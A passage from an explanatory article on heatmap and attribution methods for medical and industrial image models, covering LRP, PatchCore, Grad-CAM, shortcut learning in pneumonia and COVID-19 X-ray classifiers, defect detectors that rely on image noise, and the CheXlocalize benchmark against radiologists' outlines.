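Suppose the output score is 6 and three neurons contributed 5, 3 and −2 to it. These contributions become the neurons' relevances. If two earlier neurons contributed 6 and 2 to the first neuron, its relevance of 5 is divided between them in proportion, giving 5 × 6/8 = 3.75 and 5 × 2/8 = 1.25. The total relevance stays at 6 in every layer down to the pixels.

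LRP keeps the negative values that Grad-CAM discards, so the colours in their heatmaps can mean different things. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020) applies LRP to tissue slides, with red pixels supporting a category and blue pixels contradicting it. On a typical Grad-CAM overlay, blue means a low value. A doctor who knows only one of these conventions could badly misread a heatmap that uses the other.

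Pixel scores can add up to the correct total and still be divided badly. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies the sum but gives every pixel score the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against it. They define LRP as a set of constraints that different formulas can satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different explanations for two networks whose outputs always match. In their example, both networks output 1 when the inputs are 3 and 1. The formula above assigns those inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in one network, and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

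### Anomaly maps

A factory may have thousands of photographs of good parts and very few of defects, so it can't easily train a classifier to recognise each fault. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which needs only the photographs of good parts. It builds on a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

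PatchCore runs each photograph of a good part through this network and takes the features from its middle layers. These features form a grid, and each position holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the image and its immediate surroundings. PatchCore stores these lists in a memory bank. Roth and colleagues avoid the final layers because those have lost fine detail and are specialised for recognising everyday objects.

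The bank quickly becomes large. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses a 28 by 28 grid of 784 patches per image, so 200 to 300 images produce about 200,000 lists. PatchCore therefore keeps only a subset, chosen so that every discarded patch is close to one that remains.

The software measures the distance from each patch in the image of a new part to the nearest stored patch. Real patches have hundreds of features or more, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the bank contains the patches (1, 2) and (4, 2). A new patch at (1, 3) is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so it scores 1 and looks normal. A new patch at (4, 6) is 4 away from (4, 2) and 5 away from (1, 2), so it scores 4. The largest patch score becomes the score for the whole image. The original version of PatchCore also adjusts the image score according to how unusual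 the nearest stored patch is among the normal ones.

To draw the anomaly map, the software places each patch's distance at its position on the grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and blurs it slightly. With 28 cells across a 224-pixel image, each cell is 8 pixels wide, compared with 32 pixels in a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid. On MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs that Lee used to test Clef-flash, Roth and colleagues reached an AUROC of up to 0.996 for distinguishing images with defects from those without.

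PatchCore computes its heatmap and anomaly score from the same distances, so the peak of the map, before blurring, is the patch that set the score. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this, because it estimates afterwards which regions a classifier used. PatchCore can mark only patches whose features differ from those in its bank of stored patches. It compares each patch with the entire bank, so parts don't have to line up exactly between photographs, but a normal component in the wrong position may match a stored patch from elsewhere and go unmarked.

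The method also works outside factories. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) applies PatchCore to medical images.

### What changes with vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each as a list of numbers. At that size, a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Each layer updates every square's list using information from the other squares, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes.

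Occlusion and integrated gradients work much as before, since occlusion needs only the outputs and integrated gradients needs only the gradients. Grad-CAM needs a feature map, so developers arrange the 196 lists in a grid and use that as the map. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), for example, takes the lists from the transformer's final block. By then each list contains information from all over the image, so a high value at one position may partly reflect something elsewhere.

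Other methods follow the attention weights through the network. Wollek and colleagues used one that multiplies each layer's weights by their gradients for the chosen disease, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the results across layers to estimate how much information from each square reached the output. The gradients are needed because attention weights alone can be irrelevant to the decision, as Lee found with Clef-flash. On the same transformer, this method beat Grad-CAM in all of Wollek and colleagues' tests, including those of faithfulness. Wollek and colleagues attribute this to the method using many layers, whereas Grad-CAM uses one.

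The resulting map is still only 14 cells wide, so each cell covers a 2.5 cm width of a 35 cm X-ray. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* argues that developers shouldn't choose between Grad-CAM and attention methods just for convenience, and uses images of semiconductor wafers to test how well each suits different networks.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

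Grad-CAM, now ten years old, is still the most common explanation method in medical imaging research. Bhati and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of 3D scans published since 2018 and found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most frequently reported family of methods. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review from September 2026, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method, attention maps for 9 and SHAP for 6. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) covers 305 studies that explained a model after training. Of these, 163 used visual methods such as Grad-CAM, and 111 used methods such as SHAP and LIME, which can also rank non-image data like laboratory results.

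Industrial researchers make similar choices. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026) describes Grad-CAM and its relatives as among the most common explanations in visual inspection. It adds that developers increasingly train other models on the heatmaps as rough defect outlines, instead of drawing the outlines by hand. *Explainable Temporal Attention-based Defect Detection For Fillet Joints* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to welding video. PatchCore remains a standard baseline for anomaly maps, including in *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), which tests methods for small computers near the production line.

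These sources describe published research. They don't cover which methods commercial hospital or factory software uses, and a vendor's overlay may come from a method that none of them describes.

### Why two methods can mark different places

Two correctly programmed methods can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a pneumothorax score equals the strength of the weaker of two signs, a thin line at the edge of the lung and the absence of blood vessels beyond it. If the line has strength 1 and the missing vessels have strength 3, the score is min(1, 3) = 1. If either sign were absent, the score would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare integrated gradients with the Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, and the comparison extends easily to occlusion.

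| Method | Credit for the line | Credit for the missing vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion marks both signs because removing either one reduces the score to 0. Integrated gradients strengthens both signs together from zero. The line is weaker throughout, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley method adds the signs one at a time in both possible orders. Whichever sign comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so averaging the two orders splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these last two answers is "somewhat subjective".

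Heatmaps also vary with the chosen layer, the baseline and the size of the regions. Retraining the model can move the highlighted region too. Wollek and colleagues compared maps from separately trained models of the same design, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Grad-CAM maps averaged 0.12 and attention-based maps averaged 0.57.

When two heatmaps conflict, Aktas and colleagues warn radiologists against believing the one that marks the suspected lesion, because they would then be using the map to confirm their first impression instead of to check the model. If one map marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image, Aktas and colleagues advise radiologists to consult the validation data, report the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and read the scan independently.

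### Where, but not what

A Grad-CAM heatmap can't show which patterns the model found in a red area. A network may have hundreds or thousands of feature maps, each responding to a different pattern, and Grad-CAM adds their weighted activations into one number per cell. A value of 2 could come from a sharp edge with activation 4 and weight 0.5, or from a grainy texture with activation 10 and weight 0.2. Both cells would be the same shade of red, although the edge might indicate a fracture and the texture might indicate image noise.

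PatchCore loses the same kind of information when it reduces a difference to a distance. In the earlier example, the patch at (4, 6) was 4 away from the stored patch at (4, 2). A patch at (8, 2) is also 4 away, but it differs in the other feature. If one feature measured colour and the other texture, a stain and a scratch would be equally bright on the map.

Prabhakaran and colleagues try to restore some of this information with MorphoSHAP, which divides an image into shapes instead of squares or pixels and uses SHAP to estimate how much each shape contributes. A result can be "large elongated structure, +0.41". This is more informative than a red patch, but a long thin shape on a metal surface could be a crack, a scratch or a hair, so the inspector still has to look at the part to find out which.

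## X-ray and factory models that were right for the wrong reasons

The best-known shortcuts come from chest X-rays, where researchers found classifiers that did well in testing partly by detecting which hospital had taken the image.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without, was 0.931 on new images from the same two places. It fell to 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals, which had supplied no training images.

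The network also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. If you pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, roughly three times in four the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right. Most of the remaining pairs come from a single hospital, and on those the rule does no better than chance. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule would score 0.861.

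To test whether the network relied on this, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on those from Indiana. The effect was similar but weaker when the NIH had the higher pneumonia rate. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in the last row is far too large to be due to chance.

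In addition to their pneumonia network, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images. They then computed heatmaps for this second network on 100 NIH X-rays. On average, 36 of the 49 squares in the heatmap grid were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. The heatmaps show that clues to the hospital were spread across most of the image, but not which clues the pneumonia network used. If that network relied on evidence spread this widely, a heatmap of it might have been hard to read.

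The problem remains even when a network is trained at a single hospital. A network could also tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

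### COVID-19 detectors and the markers outside the lungs

Two years later, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on data in which source and diagnosis were even more strongly linked. They took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections perfectly separated the sick from the healthy. Joseph Janizek, a doctoral student who helped expose the problem, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a system can "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

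DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detectors as described in published papers. They took 408 positive X-rays from GitHub-COVID, an online collection gathered largely from figures in scientific articles, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Detectors trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the American and online ones, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

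A drop like this could have an innocent cause. Doctors tend to publish striking X-rays, so the online cases may have been easier than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19 on it. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

Testing had shown that something was wrong, and heatmaps suggested what the problem was. DeGrave and colleagues made them with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many real X-rays as starting points instead of using one black image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the picture, the left and right markers, or arrows that someone had drawn on the published images.

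They then tested the suggestion by editing X-rays. They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, also raised the odds sharply. The edits show that the detector relied on the markers in these images, whether or not the heatmap method is trustworthy.

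Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team eventually audited hundreds of such models. Their main advice was that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases.

### Printed text and false COVID-19 alarms

Researchers often call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for it in models trained without diagnoses or defect labels. The paper covers both X-rays and factory products, which makes it useful for comparing the two.

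In their X-ray example, Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other developers build on). It learned from medical images and their captions, and it turns each new image into a list of numbers. They trained a simple COVID-19 classifier on these lists, using 2,597 images from the NIH, all negative, and 535 from the GitHub collection, of which 342 were positive.

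The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images alone. It classified every NIH test image correctly, but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 GitHub test images from patients without COVID-19, a false positive rate of 40%. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be a serious problem compared with no errors on the NIH images.

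To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined the foundation model, PubMedCLIP, before the classifier. PubMedCLIP represents each image as a list of numbers and measures how similar two images are by multiplying their lists number by number and adding the results. For example, the similarity of (3, 1) and (2, 0) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, divides that total among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, it linked the text printed on one scan with the text printed on the other. Both scans did show COVID-19 patients, but the model had matched them by their lettering.

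Heatmaps of the trained classifier fit this account. They showed that printed annotations on the positive scans counted towards a COVID-19 prediction and that marks in the upper right corner of the negative scans counted against it. Most negative training images came from the NIH and had its marks. A healthy patient's scan from GitHub lacked these marks, so it was missing one of the features the classifier used to call a scan negative.

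Anyone who knew where each image came from could have found the 40% figure by scoring the two sources separately. BiLRP didn't need that information, and it located the fault in a component that many other classifiers might share. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by BIFOLD, the researchers' Berlin institute, describes such foundation models as "a single point of failure". PubMedCLIP's own tendency to read text came from CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the internet.

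Kauffmann and colleagues tested a repair on CLIP, using photographs of trucks. The photographs of garbage trucks often had a text logo in the corner, and when the researchers pasted a similar logo onto every photograph, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the five feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy with the logos returned to 85.0%. Removing 20 feature maps reduced it to 81.2%. They reported no such repair for the X-ray classifier.

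### A defect detector that relied on image noise

The factory example uses the product photographs of MVTec AD. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector, D2Neighbors, that compares a new photograph with pictures of faultless products pixel by pixel. PatchCore compares features of small patches instead. The anomaly score of a new image x is:

o(x) = −(1/γ) ln[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)]

Here u₁ to uₙ are the N faultless pictures, and ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of x and those of picture j. The rest of the formula is a soft minimum, which gives the closest pictures the most weight. If there are two faultless pictures, at squared distances of 2 and 10 from x, and γ is 1, the score is about 2.7, whereas a plain average would be 6. A larger γ brings the score closer to 2.

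On five types of product (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), the detector's average F1 score was 0.92. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × defects caught / (2 × defects caught + false alarms + missed defects)

A perfect detector scores 1. By this measure the simple detector was as good as PatchCore, which also averaged 0.92.

The researchers then traced the anomaly score back to the image. They first divided the score among the faultless pictures, with nearly all of it going to the closest ones. In the example above, the picture at distance 2 receives more than 99.9%. They then divided each picture's share among the image's pixels according to how much each pixel differed from the same pixel in that picture. The heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background.

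Kauffmann and colleagues also divided the score by frequency to find out what the detector was responding to there. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). They added a step that converts the image into these patterns and back, which leaves the image and its score unchanged but lets the software assign part of the score to each pattern.

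Most of the background's contribution came from high frequencies, which captured details that are not defects, such as the wood grain, the toothbrush bristles, specks on the pills and the lettering on the capsules. The real defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies. The ordinary heatmap was brightest on the defect, so an inspector who saw only that heatmap would have had little reason to worry.

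Small differences matter because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose, with invented figures, that fine noise makes each value differ by 0.02 from the closest faultless picture. The squared differences add up to about 60. A scratch that changes 300 values by 0.4 adds 48, so the scratched part scores about 108 and exceeds an alarm threshold of 100. If a cleaner image halves the noise, the noise contributes only about 15. The same scratch then gives a total of about 63, and the part passes.

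Kauffmann and colleagues produced this failure by changing how the software shrinks photographs to the size the detector needs, a change that any software update might make. The original method kept some pixels and dropped the others, which preserves graininess. The new, better method blends neighbouring pixels. After the switch, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score for wood fell most, from 0.93 to 0.67, while the score for pills hardly changed. Ordinary testing would not have predicted this, because the original test photographs had been shrunk in the same way as the training ones.

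The fix was to blur every image slightly, over an area of 11 × 11 pixels, both when building the detector and when using it.

| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, new resizing | With blur, original resizing | With blur, new resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore had a milder form of the same weakness. Its worst result was on toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64, possibly because the new resizing made thin bent bristles too faint to detect. The blur helped both detectors even under the original conditions. It might hurt detection of hair-thin cracks, so a factory would have to test it on its own parts. The resizing change was simulated, and the study doesn't show how often real production lines fail this way.

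An earlier paper from the same group suggests that D2Neighbors is not an isolated case. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) compared how well three detectors found defects with how closely their heatmaps matched the defect outlines. They subtracted the second figure from the first and called the result a Clever Hans score. A detector built on a pretrained network reached an AUROC of 96.4% on toothbrushes, but its heatmaps had only 20.4% similarity to the outlines, giving it a Clever Hans score of 76.0. Another detector correctly rejected a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, but it relied on fine details around the rim. A high score is only a reason to investigate, since a badly computed heatmap would also produce one.

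The pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers picked up a coincidence in their X-ray training data, and better data would have removed it. But a factory detector that adds up squared differences over the whole image will respond to noise however many good parts it is trained on. Kauffmann and colleagues trace this problem to the detectors' design, so they changed the design.

### Can a heatmap reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

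The auditors in these cases were experts looking for flaws, and DeGrave's team already knew from Zech's work that text on X-rays could mislead a model. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the auditor has no such suspicion.

In one study, researchers planted shortcuts in the training images so that they would know which features the models had learned to rely on. Some models estimated a child's stage of growth from an X-ray of the hand. In the training images, the researchers stamped a hospital tag, "MGH", on every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. In normal models, the tag changed the prediction less than 10% of the time. Other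 models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

Four attribution methods performed fairly well when the image contained the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

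Heatmaps can give auditors false alarms. When a normal model received an X-ray with the tag, the heatmaps still marked the tag, even though the model wasn't using it. Their similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. A bright patch over some lettering is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model relies on the lettering, and DeGrave and colleagues were right to swap the markers before drawing a conclusion.

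The second concerns images without the tag. A heatmap of such an image can't highlight the tag, so an auditor would have to notice something else odd about it. The heatmaps from normal and tag-reliant models did differ, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, but an auditor has no normal model to compare with. Heatmaps can also differ this much between two sound models, as Wollek and colleagues found when they retrained their pneumothorax networks.

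Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
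|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps made people a little more doubtful about the faulty model, but a neutral rating of 3 wouldn't keep a model out of a hospital. Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores, which measure how much a model depends on a feature the user names in advance, tended to reject it. The study used images of dogs, so a radiologist might do better with X-rays, where lettering is more obviously irrelevant.

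*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations expose an unknown shortcut and argues that some of them may. Whether an auditor notices a shortcut depends largely on how common it is. Nearly every chest X-ray has a side marker, so an auditor who looks at a few dozen heatmaps will see markers highlighted repeatedly. If a shortcut appears on one image in 500, the auditor may never open an image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to choose images that contain the suspected feature and to compute the heatmap for the category it would favour, but auditors can only do this if they already suspect a particular feature.

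### Whether validation could replace explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They see thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, as a more direct way to those goals. *To explain or not to explain?* describes a similar view, that clinicians need accurate and validated outputs more than they need to know how a system produced them. It adds that an explanation can lead clinicians to assume a causal link where the model has found only a correlation.

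The pneumonia study supports them. A heatmap can't show how many patients a shortcut will harm. The test in Indiana exposed the problem without any heatmap, and it measured how well the model worked at a new hospital, which a hospital buying the software would want to know.

But validation reveals a shortcut only if the test images break the link between the shortcut and the disease, and images from another hospital may not. Doctors treat pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest to drain the air, so many X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients with pneumothorax already have drains, and a network detects the condition in 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, and would be about the same at any other hospital that uses drains as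 often, but its sensitivity is only 40% for untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

If a heatmap kept marking the drain, the developers would know to test those 20 patients separately. Similarly, the frequency analysis of the defect detector gave Kauffmann and colleagues a reason to try a different resizing method. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as old ones, so external testing might not expose a model that uses either as a shortcut. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

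That goes further than their evidence. Heatmaps are only one source of ideas about what to test. Zech and colleagues raised the problem of drains without a heatmap, because they knew how doctors treat the condition, and they found the reversed colours by looking at the images. Ghassemi and colleagues have the better case about what should decide whether a model is fit for use. But their objection is aimed at explanations for single patients, so heatmaps can still be used to audit a whole model, provided that someone follows up each suspicious one with a test. A September 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, similarly treats faithful explanations and predictive performance as separate properties that must be checked separately, and it still calls for validation at outside hospitals and on future patients.

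Suitable test images can be hard to get. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that medical data are scarce and costly, and that patients without the shortcut are often a small minority.

### Newer ways to find shortcuts

One answer to the shortage is to generate the images. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a generative model that lets developers change one feature of a chest X-ray and see whether a classifier's output changes when it shouldn't. The marker swap in the COVID-19 study was a smaller version of this test. A practical drawback of heatmaps, according to the paper, is that experts have to review large sets of them by hand to spot a shortcut. The risk with edited images is that the software may also alter other features.

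Other researchers compare heatmaps by computer. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) follows an earlier study by the same team of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. That study compared the regions that mattered for the diagnosis with those that mattered for predicting a patient's sex or race. It found that the networks used these characteristics even where people could see no sign of them in the scan, so a person looking at the heatmaps one at a time would have had nothing to recognise. The auditor must still decide which characteristics to check.

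Several 2026 papers examine the network's internals instead of the image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses probes, small models that test what information a larger one has stored. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tries to trace shortcuts based on X-ray annotations to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between image regions. It argues that earlier studies established that medical models take shortcuts, but not how.

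*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) addresses unsuspected shortcuts, using the example of chest drains in X-rays of pneumothorax. The researchers broke down the internal signals of an X-ray model into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated images with pneumothorax from those without. They asked a language model to rate how suspicious each feature was. In one version, they asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, they asked only whether it marked something that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax, so the language model had to recognise the drain as a shortcut without a hint. They used the most suspicious features to label the images automatically and to adjust how much a classifier relied on those features. This should work best for shortcuts that have a name, like a drain or a side marker. The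 noise that misled the defect detector would be harder to describe in words.

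## Do heatmaps mark what a radiologist would mark?

A radiologist reading a single X-ray usually wants a heatmap to mark the disease, although a heatmap that highlights a side marker may expose a flaw in the classifier. Researchers measure how often heatmaps mark the disease by comparing them with radiologists' outlines. The best-known comparison is CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark of seven heatmap methods and ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital.

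### Seven methods against radiologists' outlines

Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test X-rays, and the researchers treated these outlines as correct. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely one group of experts matches another, and marked the single point that best represented each finding. These three radiologists knew which findings were present, and the researchers scored a heatmap only if the network had detected the finding, so the comparison tested location, not diagnosis.

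The main measure was overlap, or intersection over union. It is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

A heatmap has no outline, so the software picks a cutoff and keeps the pixels above it. Suppose a radiologist outlines 30 cm² of fluid and the heatmap marks 50 cm², of which 20 cm² lies inside the outline. Together they cover 30 + 50 − 20 = 60 cm², so the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33, of the combined area.

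The other measure, hit rate, uses only the heatmap's highest point. If that point falls inside the reference outline, the heatmap scores a hit, even if the rest fits badly. Three hits on four X-rays give a hit rate of 75%. The heatmap in the example above, with an overlap of 0.33, could score a hit or a miss depending on where its highest point lies.

Five of the seven methods were Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. The other two were Eigen-CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern from a layer's feature maps, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower.

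The gap was widest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76% lower and hit rate 66% lower. The test set contained few lesions, so the true gap in hit rate could be from about 35% to 92%. The heatmaps also located support devices, such as tubes and pacemaker wires, poorly. The network detected these devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's peak landed on one only 35.5% of the time.

Heatmaps had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On consolidation, the heatmaps' overlap was more than twice as high, probably because consolidation has vague edges and two careful radiologists can outline the same patch quite differently. The heatmaps' hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

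### Small and irregular findings

Heatmaps match small findings poorly largely because their grid is coarse. A nodule 2 cm across covers about 3 cm². If a heatmap marks one square 5 cm wide and the nodule lies entirely inside it, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) is still only 3/25, or 0.12. The coarse grid matters much less for a large finding such as an enlarged heart. If the heart covers 150 cm², the heatmap marks 175 cm² and they share 130 cm², the overlap is 130/195, or 0.67.

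Shape matters too, because a smooth heatmap blob can't follow a thin tube or the narrow rim of air in a pneumothorax. In the CheXlocalize study, overlap was higher for larger findings and lower for more elongated or irregular ones. Heatmaps also tended to merge separate lesions into one large patch, although the number of lesions had no clear effect on overlap.

Overlap was somewhat higher when the network was more confident (rank correlation 0.285). The researchers suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. But the analysis included false alarms, which have no true outline and so no overlap. Part of the correlation may therefore exist because confident predictions are more often right.

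### Comparison with models trained to locate disease

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight heatmap methods with two models trained to locate disease. These were a U-Net trained on outlines of pneumothorax and a RetinaNet trained on boxes around pneumonia. The heatmaps came from classifiers trained only to detect whether each X-ray showed the disease.

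The researchers measured precision (the share of marked pixels that were diseased) and recall (the share of diseased pixels that were marked). They combined the results across all cutoffs into a single score, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated model (U-Net or RetinaNet) | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap method, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average map for all patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
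| Worst heatmap method, smoothed integrated gradients | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The most telling comparison is with the average map, which the researchers made by averaging all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images. It shows where the disease usually is and contains no information about the patient being tested. Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients by scoring whole regions instead of pixels, did better than the average map on both diseases. Grad-CAM did no better than the average map on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia.

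The dedicated models had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of images with the correct region marked. But a hospital that wants to locate a pneumothorax has no reason to forgo that training, and Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or outlining model for that purpose.

### Scrambling the weights and retraining the network

A heatmap can match the anatomy without reflecting anything the network has learned. To test for this, Arun and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the final layer and working back to the first. Randomizing every layer erases what the network learned about pneumonia, so the heatmap should then look very different from the original. A heatmap method passed if the two maps were less alike than maps of two randomly chosen X-rays.

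Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. XRAI, which localised best, failed on both, while Grad-CAM passed on both. For two of the smoothed methods, maps from a network with random weights matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did.

A heatmap can look similar after the model's weights are scrambled because it draws partly on the X-ray itself. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, for example, a bright rib can stand out even if the gradients are meaningless, because the method scales each pixel's score by its brightness. XRAI divides the X-ray into regions along visible edges, which don't move when the weights change.

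Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it describes their effect correctly.

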